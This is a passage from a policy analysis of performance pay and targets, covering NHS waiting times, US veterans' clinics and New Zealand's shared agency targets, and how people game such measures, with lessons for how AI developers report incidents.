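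The evidence is thinner than the warnings suggest. GAO found little research on the question and only six relevant studies, so it relied heavily on experts. It also studied workers rather than executives, who usually can't personally keep an injury from being recorded but can set bonuses for the managers below them. David Michaels, then head of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), said the agency strongly disapproved of "bonuses for managers that drive down injury rates", as well as prizes for workers who don't report injuries, according to the lawyers Downs and Conn.

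Under-reporting also complicates the finding that executives often miss safety targets. Employers keep the injury records that go to OSHA. A standard definition and the risk of a penalty make it harder to invent a good result, but nobody outside the company counts the injuries. A company that misses its injury target may be more dangerous than one that meets it, or it may just report its injuries more honestly.

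### Microsoft's pay for security

In 2024 Microsoft decided to tie part of its senior executives' pay to security. A security target is a closer parallel to AI incident sharing than an injury target, because software companies, like AI developers, can have serious failures that outsiders know nothing about.

Microsoft's earlier bonuses show why the wording of such a plan matters. Badawi and Bartlett report that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a target bonus of $7.5 million for fiscal 2022, 10 per cent of which depended on culture, diversity and sustainability. The directors decided that he had greatly exceeded their expectations and paid 165 per cent of that part, about $1.24 million. They cited increases in the share of employees from several ethnic groups, though no group's share had grown by more than one percentage point. They also credited him with a culture that had evolved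 "while staying true" to the company's values.

The following year he got 110 per cent. The directors' reasons included layoffs carried out with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees" and unspecified sustainability goals. The directors may have been right on every point, but a shareholder couldn't have worked out either percentage from their reasons.

If the directors judge security in the same way, the payout will reflect their opinion of the executives' work but show little about whether customers are safer. A count of break-ins wouldn't reliably show this either, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more intrusions, and its record may look worse even though its security has improved. An executive whose pay depended on a low count would have a reason to delay better monitoring.

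Outsiders could learn more from figures that don't depend on a company's willingness to find its own problems. Independent researchers who report flaws in Microsoft's products, for example, know when they reported each one and can see when the company fixed it, so a bonus for fixing those flaws quickly would be fairly easy to check. But it would cover only part of security, and executives might neglect flaws that only their own staff had found.

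### What would make a safety bonus change conduct

The easiest way to tell whether a bonus is likely to change conduct is to ask how an executive could earn it without making anyone safer.

| What the bonus rewards | Who produces the figure | A way to earn it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Few recordable injuries | The employer, under government rules | Discourage reports, or treat injuries as first aid |
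| A low severity score | The manager of the site, with a company review | Give incidents lower values |
| Lower company emissions | The company, often under government rules | Sell a dirty plant to another owner |
| A good culture | The directors | Give favourable examples |
| Quick repair of flaws that outsiders report | Outsiders and the company together | Neglect flaws that only staff know about |

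Giving safety more weight in executive pay helps only if the measure is hard to fake. If Transocean had doubled the weight of safety without changing the measures, it would have paid its executives more for 2010, and rig managers might have felt more pressure to give incidents low values. A board should therefore find a measure it trusts before tying much pay to it. An outside audit, access to raw incident logs and protection for whistleblowers all make a figure more trustworthy.

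Directors could also announce in advance which events will cancel a bonus. Such a rule at Transocean would have prevented bonus cuts from shrinking as deaths rose. It works best for a death or an explosion, which an executive can't hide from the board. When only a few employees know about an incident, the rule gives the executive another reason to hide it. The board could avoid this by paying for prompt disclosure, leaving the bonus intact when an executive reports a failure, and taking it back when it discovers that somebody concealed one.

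## Public-sector targets: English hospitals and US veterans' clinics

Safety bonuses are hard to evaluate because there is rarely an otherwise identical company without one. English hospitals allow a better comparison. In 2000 the government set strict limits on their waiting times, while Scotland, which had followed the same health policy until 1999, chose not to adopt them.

In the late 1990s, some patients of the National Health Service (NHS), which treats people free of charge, waited more than a year for a routine operation. New limits required English hospitals to have nobody waiting more than 18 months at the end of March 2001. The limit then fell by three months at a time, reaching six months in December 2005.

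From 2001 the government also gave each hospital and ambulance service a public rating of zero to three stars. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this "naming and shaming". Each rating combined about 50 measures and gave priority to a few key targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs, while successful ones got more freedom and could keep some of their surpluses. People called the system "targets and terror". Managers' jobs and reputations were at stake more than their bonuses, so the system is a test of strong incentives in general and only indirectly of pay. The last star ratings came out in July 2005.

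### England compared with Scotland

Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by spring 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. After a 75 per cent target became part of the ratings, even the worst service got close to 70 per cent. Bevan and Hood (2006) report these figures in *What's Measured Is What Matters* but warn that much of the data came from the organisations the government was rating.

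Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened without the targets. They took hospital records of patients treated between April 1997 and March 2004, left out the year in which Scotland gained control of its own health policy, and measured how waits changed in each country. If the same forces affected both countries, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the targets. Their estimates, after allowing for a trend common to both countries, work out as follows:

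| | Change in Scotland | Change in England | Effect of the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 12 days longer | 1 day shorter | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 48 days longer | 7 days shorter | 55 days shorter |

The targets mostly helped the patients with the longest waits, as the government intended. Patients with the shortest waits had to wait about a day longer.

Most of the estimated effect comes from waits getting longer in Scotland, so it depends on whether English waits would also have lengthened without the target system. There is some reason to think they would have, since waits in Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked the English system, followed a similar path to Scotland's. Allowing for health spending, staffing and patients' needs made the estimated effect slightly larger. An earlier article, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in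 England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the comparison varied between published and unpublished data, but long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both.

English hospitals also differed in how close they were to missing the target. When the share of waiting patients who would exceed the limit within the next quarter rose by one percentage point, a hospital admitted just under 1 per cent more patients. This pattern within England makes it harder to attribute the improvement to something that happened only in Scotland.

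Hospitals don't seem to have shortened waits by making care worse elsewhere. Compared with Scotland, planned admissions of the kind the targets covered rose by 11 per cent, emergency admissions didn't fall, and patients didn't go home sooner. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by a third of a percentage point, from an average of 1.7 per cent. Death rates are a crude measure of quality, though, because a patient whose hip operation goes badly usually survives.

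But the same pressure that led hospitals to treat more people also led them to take people off the list. A hospital could suspend patients who weren't medically ready or couldn't attend, and the time they were suspended didn't count towards the target. It could also remove patients altogether, for instance if another hospital had treated them. Many of these decisions were legitimate, but they shouldn't have depended on how close the hospital was to missing its target. For each extra percentage point of pressure, suspensions rose by about 2 per cent and removals by nearly 3 per cent. Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed patients' health.

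### Meeting the target without helping the patient

Bevan and Hood gathered evidence of gaming from inspectors, auditors, doctors' surveys and a parliamentary committee. Hospitals found many ways to meet a target without giving patients what it was supposed to guarantee:

- Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of coming through the door. This may have delayed help for other people who needed those ambulances.
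- Emergency patients were supposed to get a hospital bed within 12 hours, so staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured waits in emergency departments.
- A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

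The eye clinic did not have to falsify any records. It probably did see new patients faster, and an auditor who checked only those waits would have found nothing wrong. This is an especially harmful case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem because the target did not count the patients who suffered.

A few organisations instead exposed their own failures. In 2000, St George's hospital in London twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the operations before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. AI developers in an incident-sharing scheme would be expected to do roughly the same. The star ratings wouldn't have penalised St George's for those deaths or rewarded it for disclosing them. Bevan and Hood worry that honest managers learn to game targets when they see others benefit from it.

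Nobody audited the figures systematically, so it is uncertain how common the gaming was. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine NHS organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some adjustments were mistakes by junior staff, but others looked deliberate. Outside pressure exposed five of the nine cases. The following year another auditor made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19, but deliberate misreporting at only three. Bevan and Hood call the lack of regular checks an "audit hole" and suggest that ministers may have preferred not to check, since they wanted good figures as much as the managers did.

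### What a spike at eight minutes reveals

Evidence of altered figures was clearer at ambulance services. Beyond the most common response times, the number of calls normally falls gradually with each extra minute, and nothing about traffic or illness would cause a sudden change at eight minutes. But at some services, inspectors found a spike just below eight minutes and fewer calls than expected just above it. They concluded that a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

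Suppose an ambulance service gets 400 life-threatening calls and reaches 280 of them within eight minutes. That is 70 per cent, so the service misses the 75 per cent target. Staff then change 30 of the recorded times that fell between eight and nine minutes.

| Response time | Calls as they happened | Calls after staff change the records |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 minutes | 160 | 160 |
| 6–7 minutes | 64 | 64 |
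| 7–8 minutes | 56 | 86 |
| 8–9 minutes | 48 | 18 |
| 9–10 minutes | 36 | 36 |
| Over 10 minutes | 36 | 36 |
| Within 8 minutes | 70% | 77.5% |

An auditor who sees only the right-hand column can still estimate how many calls staff moved. A straight line between the neighbouring minutes, from 64 calls down to 36, predicts about 55 calls in the eighth minute and 45 in the ninth. The column shows 31 more than predicted in the eighth minute and 27 fewer in the ninth, so staff probably moved about 30 calls from the ninth minute to the eighth. The auditor can't tell which calls were moved, but knows roughly how many records to look for.

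Faster responses would have produced a different pattern. A crew that sets off sooner or takes a better route saves time on long journeys as well as on those that would have taken eight and a half minutes, so real improvement should shift the whole curve of response times to the left, rather than leaving most of it in place as altered records do. Few crews can time their arrival to within a few seconds of a limit.

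The check works only if there are many records and staff change the recorded times only slightly. If staff had changed 20-minute responses to times spread randomly between three and seven minutes, the curve would have looked smooth. The check also misses manipulated definitions. The share of emergency calls that ambulance services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and moving a call out of that class removes it from the figures.

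Another way to catch false records is to ask people who have no reason to lie. According to official figures for 2004–05, hospitals dealt with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported being dealt with that quickly. Patients may misremember or start counting earlier than the hospital does, but a 19-point gap is large enough to justify checking the hospitals' recorded times.

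### Did the four-hour target do more good than harm?

Emergency departments also had a spike just before four hours, but it didn't necessarily mean the same thing. A doctor can decide to admit a patient who has been waiting for three hours and 50 minutes, but an ambulance crew can't choose how far away it is when a call comes in.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for side effects of the four-hour target using data from all 155 English hospital organisations between 2003 and 2006. They tested critics' predictions that hospitals would neglect whatever the target didn't measure and would make waits look shorter than they were. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of either side effect.

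This seems to contradict Bevan and Hood, but the two articles use different evidence. Bevan and Hood describe particular abuses, mostly before 2004 and under several different targets. Kelman and Friedman looked for effects across all hospitals under one target. Their results could miss a practice that did serious damage at only a few hospitals, and Bevan and Hood's examples can't establish whether patients were worse off overall.

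Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated what the four-hour target did to the patients it affected. By 2011–13, the period their data cover, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within four hours. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to be fired, and hospitals had to pay fines.

They used the same idea as the ambulance check. They drew a smooth curve through the waits that were far from four hours, which the target shouldn't have affected much, and used it to estimate how long patients close to the limit would have waited without the target. The target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated those patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and deaths fell by 14 per cent.

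The target's effect on deaths was harder to estimate than its effect on waits. Patients who stay longer in an emergency department tend to be sicker, so moving some of them to an earlier time raises the death rate among patients leaving just before four hours, even if nobody's treatment changes. The economists had to subtract the effect of this reshuffling before attributing the rest of any change to the target. To do this, they assumed that the patients whom doctors hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. The assumption held up when they tested it on patients' age, which a hospital can't alter.

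There is good evidence that this spike was mostly real. In 2011–12 nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points. If altering a few recorded waits had been easy, they would presumably have done it to avoid the fines. Admissions also jumped just before four hours, and changing a recorded time doesn't admit a patient to hospital. The economists also checked the last digits of the waits, which should be spread about evenly from 0 to 9 unless somebody has tampered with the times, and found that less than 1 per cent of records were likely to be wrong.

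So the target probably saved lives, but not every target would. Time matters in an emergency, a hospital can act on it, and patients benefit from quicker decisions even when a doctor makes them to meet the target. Targets also don't work indefinitely. By June 2024 the English NHS was missing nine of its 11 main waiting-time targets, according to Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024). The think tank argues for only a few targets, based on how much care the NHS can provide.

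### Hidden waits at US veterans' clinics

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) set a target for its clinics to see patients within 14 days of the appointment date they requested, and made it part of managers' performance plans. Many clinics couldn't meet the target. In spring 2014, whistleblowers alleged that the VA's hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, kept secret waiting lists and that as many as 40 patients had died while waiting.

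Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014) reports that the department's inspector general found supervisors had pressed booking clerks to alter recorded waits, which counted towards staff bonuses and pay rises. One method was to record the earliest available date as the date the veteran wanted. A veteran who phoned on 1 March and got the earliest appointment, on 24 June, would wait 115 days, but the official wait would be zero.

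The clerk changed the recorded start of the wait but left the appointment date correct, so a check against the doctor's diary would not have revealed the change. Other veterans had asked for an appointment but weren't on the official waiting list, so their waits didn't count. For a sample of 226 patients, Phoenix had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, while the inspector general calculated 115 days.

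The inspector general's interim report called improper scheduling "systemic" throughout the veterans' health system, as quoted in American Legion's *VA Inspector General releases Phoenix report*. By the end of May investigators were looking into 42 facilities. The department had reason to expect this, because the inspector general had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, according to *Read* (2014), a post by IAVA, an organisation for veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. The inspector general had therefore done much of what Bevan and Hood wanted English auditors to do, but the false figures continued until whistleblowers went public.

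The VA Office of Inspector General's final report in August, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices*, found that obstacles to getting an appointment had harmed the quality of care in Phoenix, but it didn't establish that the delays had caused any deaths. It made 24 recommendations.

Finding out who had known what took far longer. Criminal investigators seized computers and went through 365 boxes of documents and two years of performance appraisals for nine managers, according to a later summary by the VA Office of Inspector General (2017). An AI company's records would be easier to search if the company had kept them.

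On 30 May 2014, the day he resigned, Veterans Affairs Secretary Eric Shinseki announced that no senior executive in the health system would receive a performance award that year. He also removed waiting times from staff evaluations, and the department withdrew a bonus of about $8,500 from the director in Phoenix. The change to evaluations gave staff less reason to lie about waiting times, but also less reason to shorten them. Cancelling every senior executive's award punished those who had reported honestly along with those who hadn't.

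England's targets were also harsh, but they started at 18 months and tightened over several years, so most hospitals could meet them by treating more patients. A VA clinic with too few doctors and a backlog of several months could not see everyone within 14 days. Its manager could report failure and lose money, or let the clerks change the dates. The people who altered the records often weren't those who stood to gain most, which made it easier for managers to say they hadn't known.

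### Which government jobs suit performance pay

Reviews of performance pay in government reach different conclusions, partly because they cover different jobs. Perry, Engbers and Jun (2009), in *Back to the Future?*, concluded that performance pay has repeatedly failed to deliver what its supporters promise. They thought it was more likely to work at lower levels, where duties are clearer, than among senior managers.

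Weibel, Rost and Osterloh (2010), in *Pay for Performance in the Public Sector*, pooled the results of experiments and found that performance pay improved results on dull tasks but tended to worsen them on interesting ones. The probable reason is that people who were already motivated began to see the work as something they did for money. Most of these experiments didn't involve real government jobs, so they are better evidence about motivation than about how large a civil servant's bonus should be.

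Hasnain, Manning and Pierskalla (2014), in *The Promise of Performance Pay?*, were more positive. They found that performance pay often worked in teaching, health care and tax collection, where results are observable. They found too little good research to draw a conclusion about administrators and policy staff, whose results are hard to measure. Even where performance pay worked, few studies followed employees long enough to see whether they eventually learned to game the measure.

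Reporting AI incidents involves both routine tasks and judgement. Sending a complete log to an outside body within a day is a routine task that can be checked, and a bonus for doing it might well help. Deciding whether to warn rivals about an agent's odd behaviour takes judgement, and the executive who decides has a job more like a senior official's than a tax collector's. A bonus for prompt reports wouldn't have helped OpenAI's leaders understand the warning signs that staff noticed before the attack on Hugging Face.

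### Why incidents are harder to count than waits

Real improvement and false reporting can easily occur together, because a manager under pressure will usually try several things. A hospital that needs to get 50 patients off its long-wait list might treat 40 by opening an operating theatre on Saturdays and suspend the other ten from the list. The extra operations are expensive and the suspensions are nearly free, so the temptation to suspend patients grows as the honest options run out. Proof of gaming therefore doesn't show that a target failed, and the figures may be false even where care has improved.

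An outsider can separate the two for waiting times because a wait has a beginning and an end, the patient knows roughly when both happened, and everyone agrees that shorter is better. None of this is reliably true of safety incidents. In the example below, a developer's reports fall from 40 to 20 in a year, for three different reasons.

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
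| First year | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Second year, if systems became safer | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Second year, if staff became quieter | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year, if both happened | 80 | 25% | 20 |

A board that sees only the last column can't tell these cases apart. In the bottom row, the systems became safer by 20 per cent, not the 50 per cent the reports suggest. A rise in reports is just as ambiguous, because the company may only be looking harder for incidents.

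An auditor could estimate the total number of incidents by searching independently. Suppose the developer's staff have logged 40 incidents. An auditor with access to the raw records examines a random part of them and finds 30 incidents, of which 12, or 40 per cent, are already in the staff's log. If the staff caught the same share of all incidents, the total is 40 divided by 0.4, or 100. A board could then reward staff for reporting a larger share of incidents, which rises when staff are more open but not when systems become more dangerous. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to find, or if somebody has deleted the records.

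Developers could also manipulate dates as the VA did, because they have a good deal of influence over when the clock starts for both California's reporting deadline and OpenAI's self-imposed one. A bonus for meeting such a deadline would be safer if the clock started at the monitoring system's first alarm, which a computer records automatically.

Looking for spikes near the deadline wouldn't help much, because the method needs hundreds of records and a developer may have only a handful of serious incidents a year. Bevan and Hood's other remedies would transfer more easily. They want random inspections and less certainty about exactly what inspectors will measure, so that managers can't prepare only for what will be measured. They also want inspectors to meet staff in person, because nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia nearly always get a useful tip-off from staff during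 a visit.

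## Shared targets for government chief executives in New Zealand

In 2012, New Zealand's government set ten targets that agencies could hardly meet alone, and made the heads of several agencies jointly responsible for each one. English hospitals, by contrast, were responsible only for their own waiting times. The New Zealand targets are probably the closest precedent for holding the leaders of AI developers to a joint commitment, although the agencies weren't competing for customers.

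Reforms in the late 1980s and early 1990s split the government into many small agencies. Each had a chief executive on a five-year contract who answered for what the agency produced. *Interagency Performance Targets* (Scott and Boyd, 2017), the fullest account of the shared targets programme, reports that the agencies became more efficient but neglected problems that no single agency was responsible for.

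An earlier attempt to fix this had produced mostly meetings. In the 2000s, agencies with overlapping duties formed groups called sectors, and the State Services Commission, which oversees the chief executives, praised them for joint strategies and new committees. The sectors with the best reputations had the most active governance groups and issued the most joint statements. AI developers could easily appear to cooperate in the same way, by setting up a forum and adopting a charter without sharing any incidents.

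### How the ten targets worked

The cabinet chose the ten problems and set a target for each, to be met by 2017. The official statistics agency advised on how to measure progress. Every six months the government published a line graph and a colour rating, from green to red, for each target. The chief executives proposed their own ratings and ministers confirmed or changed them, so the graphs were more trustworthy than the ratings.

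Each target had a lead minister and a lead chief executive. Brendan Boyle, who ran the Ministry of Social Development, led four of the ten targets, according to an archived page from the Public Service Commission (2018), formerly the State Services Commission.

The Commission changed its mind twice about whom to hold responsible. At first it meant to judge the lead chief executive on the group's success, but this left the others feeling less committed. By 2014 it was judging each chief executive's contribution to the joint work. It couldn't observe those contributions well from outside, so it relied on whether people behaved cooperatively, and chief executives felt it undervalued their work. By 2016 it gave everyone in a group the same assessment, whatever each had contributed. Scott and Boyd call this "undoubtedly unfair", because it can reward freeloaders and punish people who worked hard,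 but they think it produced the best results.

### How much pay was at stake

Chief executives had two kinds of performance pay. The Commission could withhold a tenth of their pay, though it rarely did, and it could award a bonus of up to 15 per cent for exceptional performance. RNZ's *Public sector chiefs could be paid more under changes* (2018) gives the government's example of an average chief executive, who earned about NZ$485,000 without a bonus and NZ$545,000 with a full one. A full bonus was therefore worth about NZ$60,000, or 11 per cent of the larger package. On average, the US companies in Badawi and Bartlett's study tied a much smaller share of pay to environmental and social targets.

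Scott and Boyd report that by 2016 the Commission was awarding bonuses for the group's achievement, but they don't say whether it also considered anything else. The Commission refused to tell RNZ who had received bonuses, citing privacy, so outsiders couldn't check whether chief executives lost money when their group fell behind.

Group bonuses came too late to explain the early progress. In 2014 the government made three targets harder because the agencies were already far ahead, and Newshub's *Government scraps bonus pay scheme for public service bosses* (2018) says the 15 per cent bonus was only introduced that year. The Commission could also reappoint chief executives for up to three more years, which gave them another reason to care about its opinion. At NZ$485,000 a year, three more years' pay was worth nearly NZ$1.5 million, far more than any bonus.

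A new government ended performance pay from 1 July 2018, according to the State Services Commission's *Senior Pay Report 2018* (2018). The government wanted to slow the growth of top salaries, but the minister responsible, Chris Hipkins, also argued that individual performance pay doesn't improve results in such complex jobs and hinders collective leadership, according to Scoop's *Performance pay for chief executives ended*. This objection is strange because the Commission had been awarding the bonuses for group results. Hipkins's account and Scott and Boyd's could both be right if the group's result was only part of what the Commission considered.

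David Hargreaves, writing for a financial news site, complained that the government had taken away "both the carrot and the stick", and expected the new contracts to cost more. The government had added the withheld tenth to base salaries and given everyone an extra week's leave. In its own example, a chief executive who would have missed the bonus gained NZ$19,000. But average pay was 7.5 per cent lower at the end of 2023 than in December 2017, according to the Public Service Commission's *Chief Executives Remuneration Disclosure*. Some of the fall probably came from appointing people on lower salaries, which the Commission had already begun to do.

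### Results, target by target

In March 2017 Paula Bennett, then the minister in charge, said the programme had improved outcomes "across every target" (Scoop's *Strong Better Public Service results* (2017)). Scott and Boyd's figures, which run to about the end of 2016, mostly support her claim, but an outcome could improve and still miss its target.

| Problem | Target | Progress |
|---|---|---|
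| People on unemployment benefit for over a year | From 78,000 to 55,000 | On course to finish early; the government changed the target in 2014 |
| Children in early education before school | From 94.7% to 98% | The share missing out roughly halved |
| Babies with all their vaccinations | From 83% to 95% | 93.5% |
| Rheumatic fever | From 4.3 to 1.4 cases per 100,000 people | Roughly halved |
| Assaults on children | End a ten-year rise and cut numbers by 5% | Falling since December 2012; expected to meet the target |
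| 18-year-olds with a basic school qualification | From 74% to 85% | On course |
| 25- to 34-year-olds with advanced qualifications | From 52% to 55%, later 60% | 56.5% |
| Crime | 15% less crime; 5% less youth crime, later 25% | Youth crime down 34% |
| Reoffending | 25% lower rate | Fell at first, then rose |
| Businesses' costs of dealing with government | 25% lower | On course until a new safety law raised costs |
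| Common dealings with government done online | From 24% to 70% | On course |

(The table has 11 rows because vaccination and rheumatic fever shared a place among the ten. Scott and Boyd also give a second set of vaccination figures, 75 and 84 per cent against a target of 85, which looks like a mix-up with the school qualification target.)

Halving rheumatic fever would leave about 2.2 cases per 100,000 people, roughly 50 per cent above the target. National averages could also hide uneven progress. Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori affairs, warned in *Better Public Services Results for Māori* (2016) that the programme might not reach its goals for Māori unless government policy became much more effective.

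### Would the figures have improved anyway?

Past trends would have produced some of the improvement anyway. The share of children in early education would have risen from 94.7 to 95.8 per cent by 2017, a third of the way to the target. Crime had been falling by about 1 per cent a year, which would have achieved around a third of the crime target. Scott and Boyd reply that every measure with earlier data improved faster than its earlier trend. Two of the ten problems had no earlier data.

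The government also chose problems where it had a good chance of success. Agencies advised on which targets they could achieve, and Scott and Boyd recommend picking problems where agencies already trust one another. That is sensible, but it means the results are weak evidence of how the method would work among organisations that don't trust each other.

Scott and Boyd reject six other explanations for the improvements, such as earlier policies, extra money and manipulated figures, because none can account for all ten. But the ten improvements need not have the same cause. Earlier work may have helped with vaccination, as some of the managers involved believed, while a recovering economy may have helped people move off benefits. Extra money is the easiest explanation to rule out, because agencies also had to find savings of 3 to 6 per cent, according to Centre for Public Impact's *Bill English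 on achieving impact-led reform in New Zealand*.

Ministers' attention is harder to rule out as an explanation for the results. Scott and Boyd argue that governments had already tried hard to solve these problems, but those governments probably hadn't published a graph of each one every six months. New Zealand also had no comparison group that got the graphs without the shared responsibility.

Scott and Boyd found no sign of systematic gaming, but they accept that some of the figures were open to it. Police could lower the crime rate by dealing with minor offences without charges. The figure for assaults on children counted only cases that a social worker had verified, and the Ministry of Social Development both led the work on that target and investigated the cases. Scott and Boyd rightly point out that a campaign against child abuse should lead to more reports, which would make the figure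 look worse. But the ministry still had some influence over which reports counted, much as an AI developer decides what counts as an incident.

The reoffending rate became misleading without any gaming. Suppose 1,000 people finish their sentences and 350 reoffend, a rate of 35 per cent. The police then keep more first-time offenders out of the courts, so only 700 people finish sentences, and 280 reoffend. The number of reoffenders has fallen by a fifth, but the rate has risen to 40 per cent because the remaining offenders are harder cases. Something like this happened in New Zealand, partly because efforts to reduce crime had succeeded. Officials then changed the measure to the number of reoffenders relative to the whole population. The new measure may well be better, but a government that changes a measure after it turns unfavourable should expect some suspicion.

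### Why the agencies cooperated

A shared target for rheumatic fever, a childhood illness that can permanently damage the heart, led New Zealand agencies to combine health and housing records, which they had avoided doing. The Ministry of Health first treated the disease as a detection problem and improved screening, but cases fell only slightly. Six months later the group tried raising awareness, again with little effect. Officials had known for some time that overcrowded housing increased the risk, but the two sets of records were separate and would be difficult to combine. The group combined them when it could see that it would otherwise miss the target.

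In Auckland, officials used the combined records to find children at risk and help their families into government-supported housing. New cases fell by 45 per cent within six months. The disease puts fewer than 200 children in hospital nationally each year, so Auckland's six-month numbers must have been small, and some of the fall may have been due to chance. But the graph gave the group a reason to abandon two approaches that weren't working well enough.

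*Determined to succeed*, a journal article on the programme, asks whether people who are committed enough to a goal will cooperate even when it's hard. Most advice on cooperation between agencies is about making it easier, for instance by cutting the number of meetings. Scott and Boyd think commitment did lead people to cooperate in this case, because the obstacles that had defeated earlier attempts were mostly still there.

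They put the commitment down to several features of the programme. Ten targets were few enough for each to matter. Ministers had made public promises that would be embarrassing to drop. Everyone expected the governing party to win the 2014 election, so officials couldn't wait for the programme to end. The reports compared results with each problem's starting point, so a big improvement that narrowly missed its target still counted as good news. Agencies competed to get their success stories into the reports.

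Scott and Boyd give less weight to rewards and punishments. They think shared responsibility helped, but that the prospect of improving ordinary people's lives mattered at least as much. Staff who worked with offenders used "RR25", short for reducing reoffending by 25 per cent, as a slogan. Scott and Boyd attribute this to the staff's sense of duty to the public rather than to their bosses' accountability for the result.

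Scott and Boyd later expanded the argument into a book, *Targeting Commitment* (2022). Both had worked at the State Services Commission, which helped run the programme and assessed the chief executives, and they carried out their four evaluations for the government. One evaluation looked for common features in 89 success stories on the Commission's website, so it couldn't show whether the failures had the same features. Being close to the programme gave them a detailed view of how the groups worked, but officials talking to Commission staff had good reason to stress public duty over bonuses.

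### How a group can dilute blame

A shared target gives an agency a reason to help others that it lacks if it answers only for its own results. But it can leave each member with less reason to make an effort. Suppose the members' combined work raises the chance of meeting a target by 60 percentage points, and each contributes equally. The table shows what one member's effort is worth to that member if success earns each member a $60,000 bonus, and if the group splits a single $60,000 bonus.

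| Members | Rise in the chance of success from one member's effort | Value if each gets $60,000 | Value if they split $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 points | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| 3 | 20 points | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | 6 points | $3,600 | $360 |

When a group grows from two members to ten, each member's effort becomes one-fifth as valuable to them if everyone gets the full bonus. If they split the bonus, it becomes one twenty-fifth as valuable, because each member has less to gain as well as less influence over the result.

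Sharing a target among more agencies also spreads the blame for missing it. If ten agencies fail together, each can point to the other nine. New Zealand's rule of giving everyone the same verdict partly addressed this, because a chief executive couldn't get off with a tenth of the blame. But the rule couldn't restore the influence that each chief executive loses in a larger group.

Scott and Boyd found that the best groups left the main decisions to two or three agencies and brought in others when needed. They cite the Ringelmann effect, the tendency of people to put in less effort as their group grows. The ten agencies working to reduce businesses' costs struggled from the start, but their goal was also confusing. The government had promised an online shop for advice to businesses, set a target for costs and then measured how much effort businesses thought it took to deal with government.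 The eight agencies that moved services online did much better, so size can't have been the whole problem.

These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that members don't influence one another. In practice, a chief executive whose bonus depends on a colleague's work has a reason to complain when the colleague does nothing, as the heads of US nuclear utilities did at their annual meetings.

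### What later governments kept

The government announced new targets in May 2017 but lost power later that year. In January 2018 its successor said the programme wouldn't continue in the same form, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Measuring Agency Results (Archived)*. Hipkins still wanted chief executives to lead jointly. One of his cabinet papers, the State Services Commission's *Public Service Legislation*, argued that joined-up services needed "joined-up leadership" and proposed new legal provisions for it.

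The next government wanted to bring back performance pay. In a directive, the Public Service Commission asked for the pay of chief executives and their deputies to reflect outcomes, according to HRD's *PSC wants public sector executive pay tied to agency performance*. The headline suggests a renewed emphasis on each agency's own results. BusinessDesk's *Workforce policy links executive pay to public sector outcomes* reported that some experts called the return of performance pay a retrograde step. By mid-2026, the published pay packages did not yet include it. The Public Service Commission's *Chief executive remuneration overview* lists only salary, pension contributions and benefits such as extra leave, worth NZ$510,000 on average.

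The habit of cooperating doesn't seem to have spread far. In May 2026 the Public Service Commissioner, Brian Roche, said public services still ran "in 42 different silos" (RNZ's *Public Service Commissioner says job cuts ‘regrettable’ but sector needs reform* (2026)). He was arguing for a reorganisation, so he had a reason to make things sound bad.

### What rival companies could copy

New Zealand's government chief executives all worked for the same employer, which could give a whole group the same assessment and decide who got another term. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answer to different boards or parent companies. These boards and parent companies could agree to use the same measure and accept the same outside judge, but each would have to give up some control over its own executives' pay.

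The agencies also had no market share to lose. When the Ministry of Health combined its records with housing data, it spent staff time and had some awkward conversations, but it did not lose patients to a competitor. In the repeated game, its loss from sharing, k, was close to zero, whereas a developer's may be large.

Judging everyone by the group's result would also be riskier among rivals. Suppose four developers agree that each chief executive will lose $1 million if the group misses its target. One company hides an incident to save a large contract, and the group fails. That company keeps the contract, while its competitors' executives bear three-quarters of the penalty. Public servants put up with this unfairness because they had little choice, but a developer's board could refuse to sign. Still, the threat of losing money because another company hid an incident might make the companies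 watch one another more closely.

The programme's choice of measures should transfer better to AI developers. Scott and Boyd distinguish outputs, which agencies control but the public may not value, from end outcomes, which people value but which change too slowly to guide work. The programme mostly used measures between the two, such as the share of babies vaccinated. Scott and Boyd suggest that managers need to see the effect of a change within about six months.

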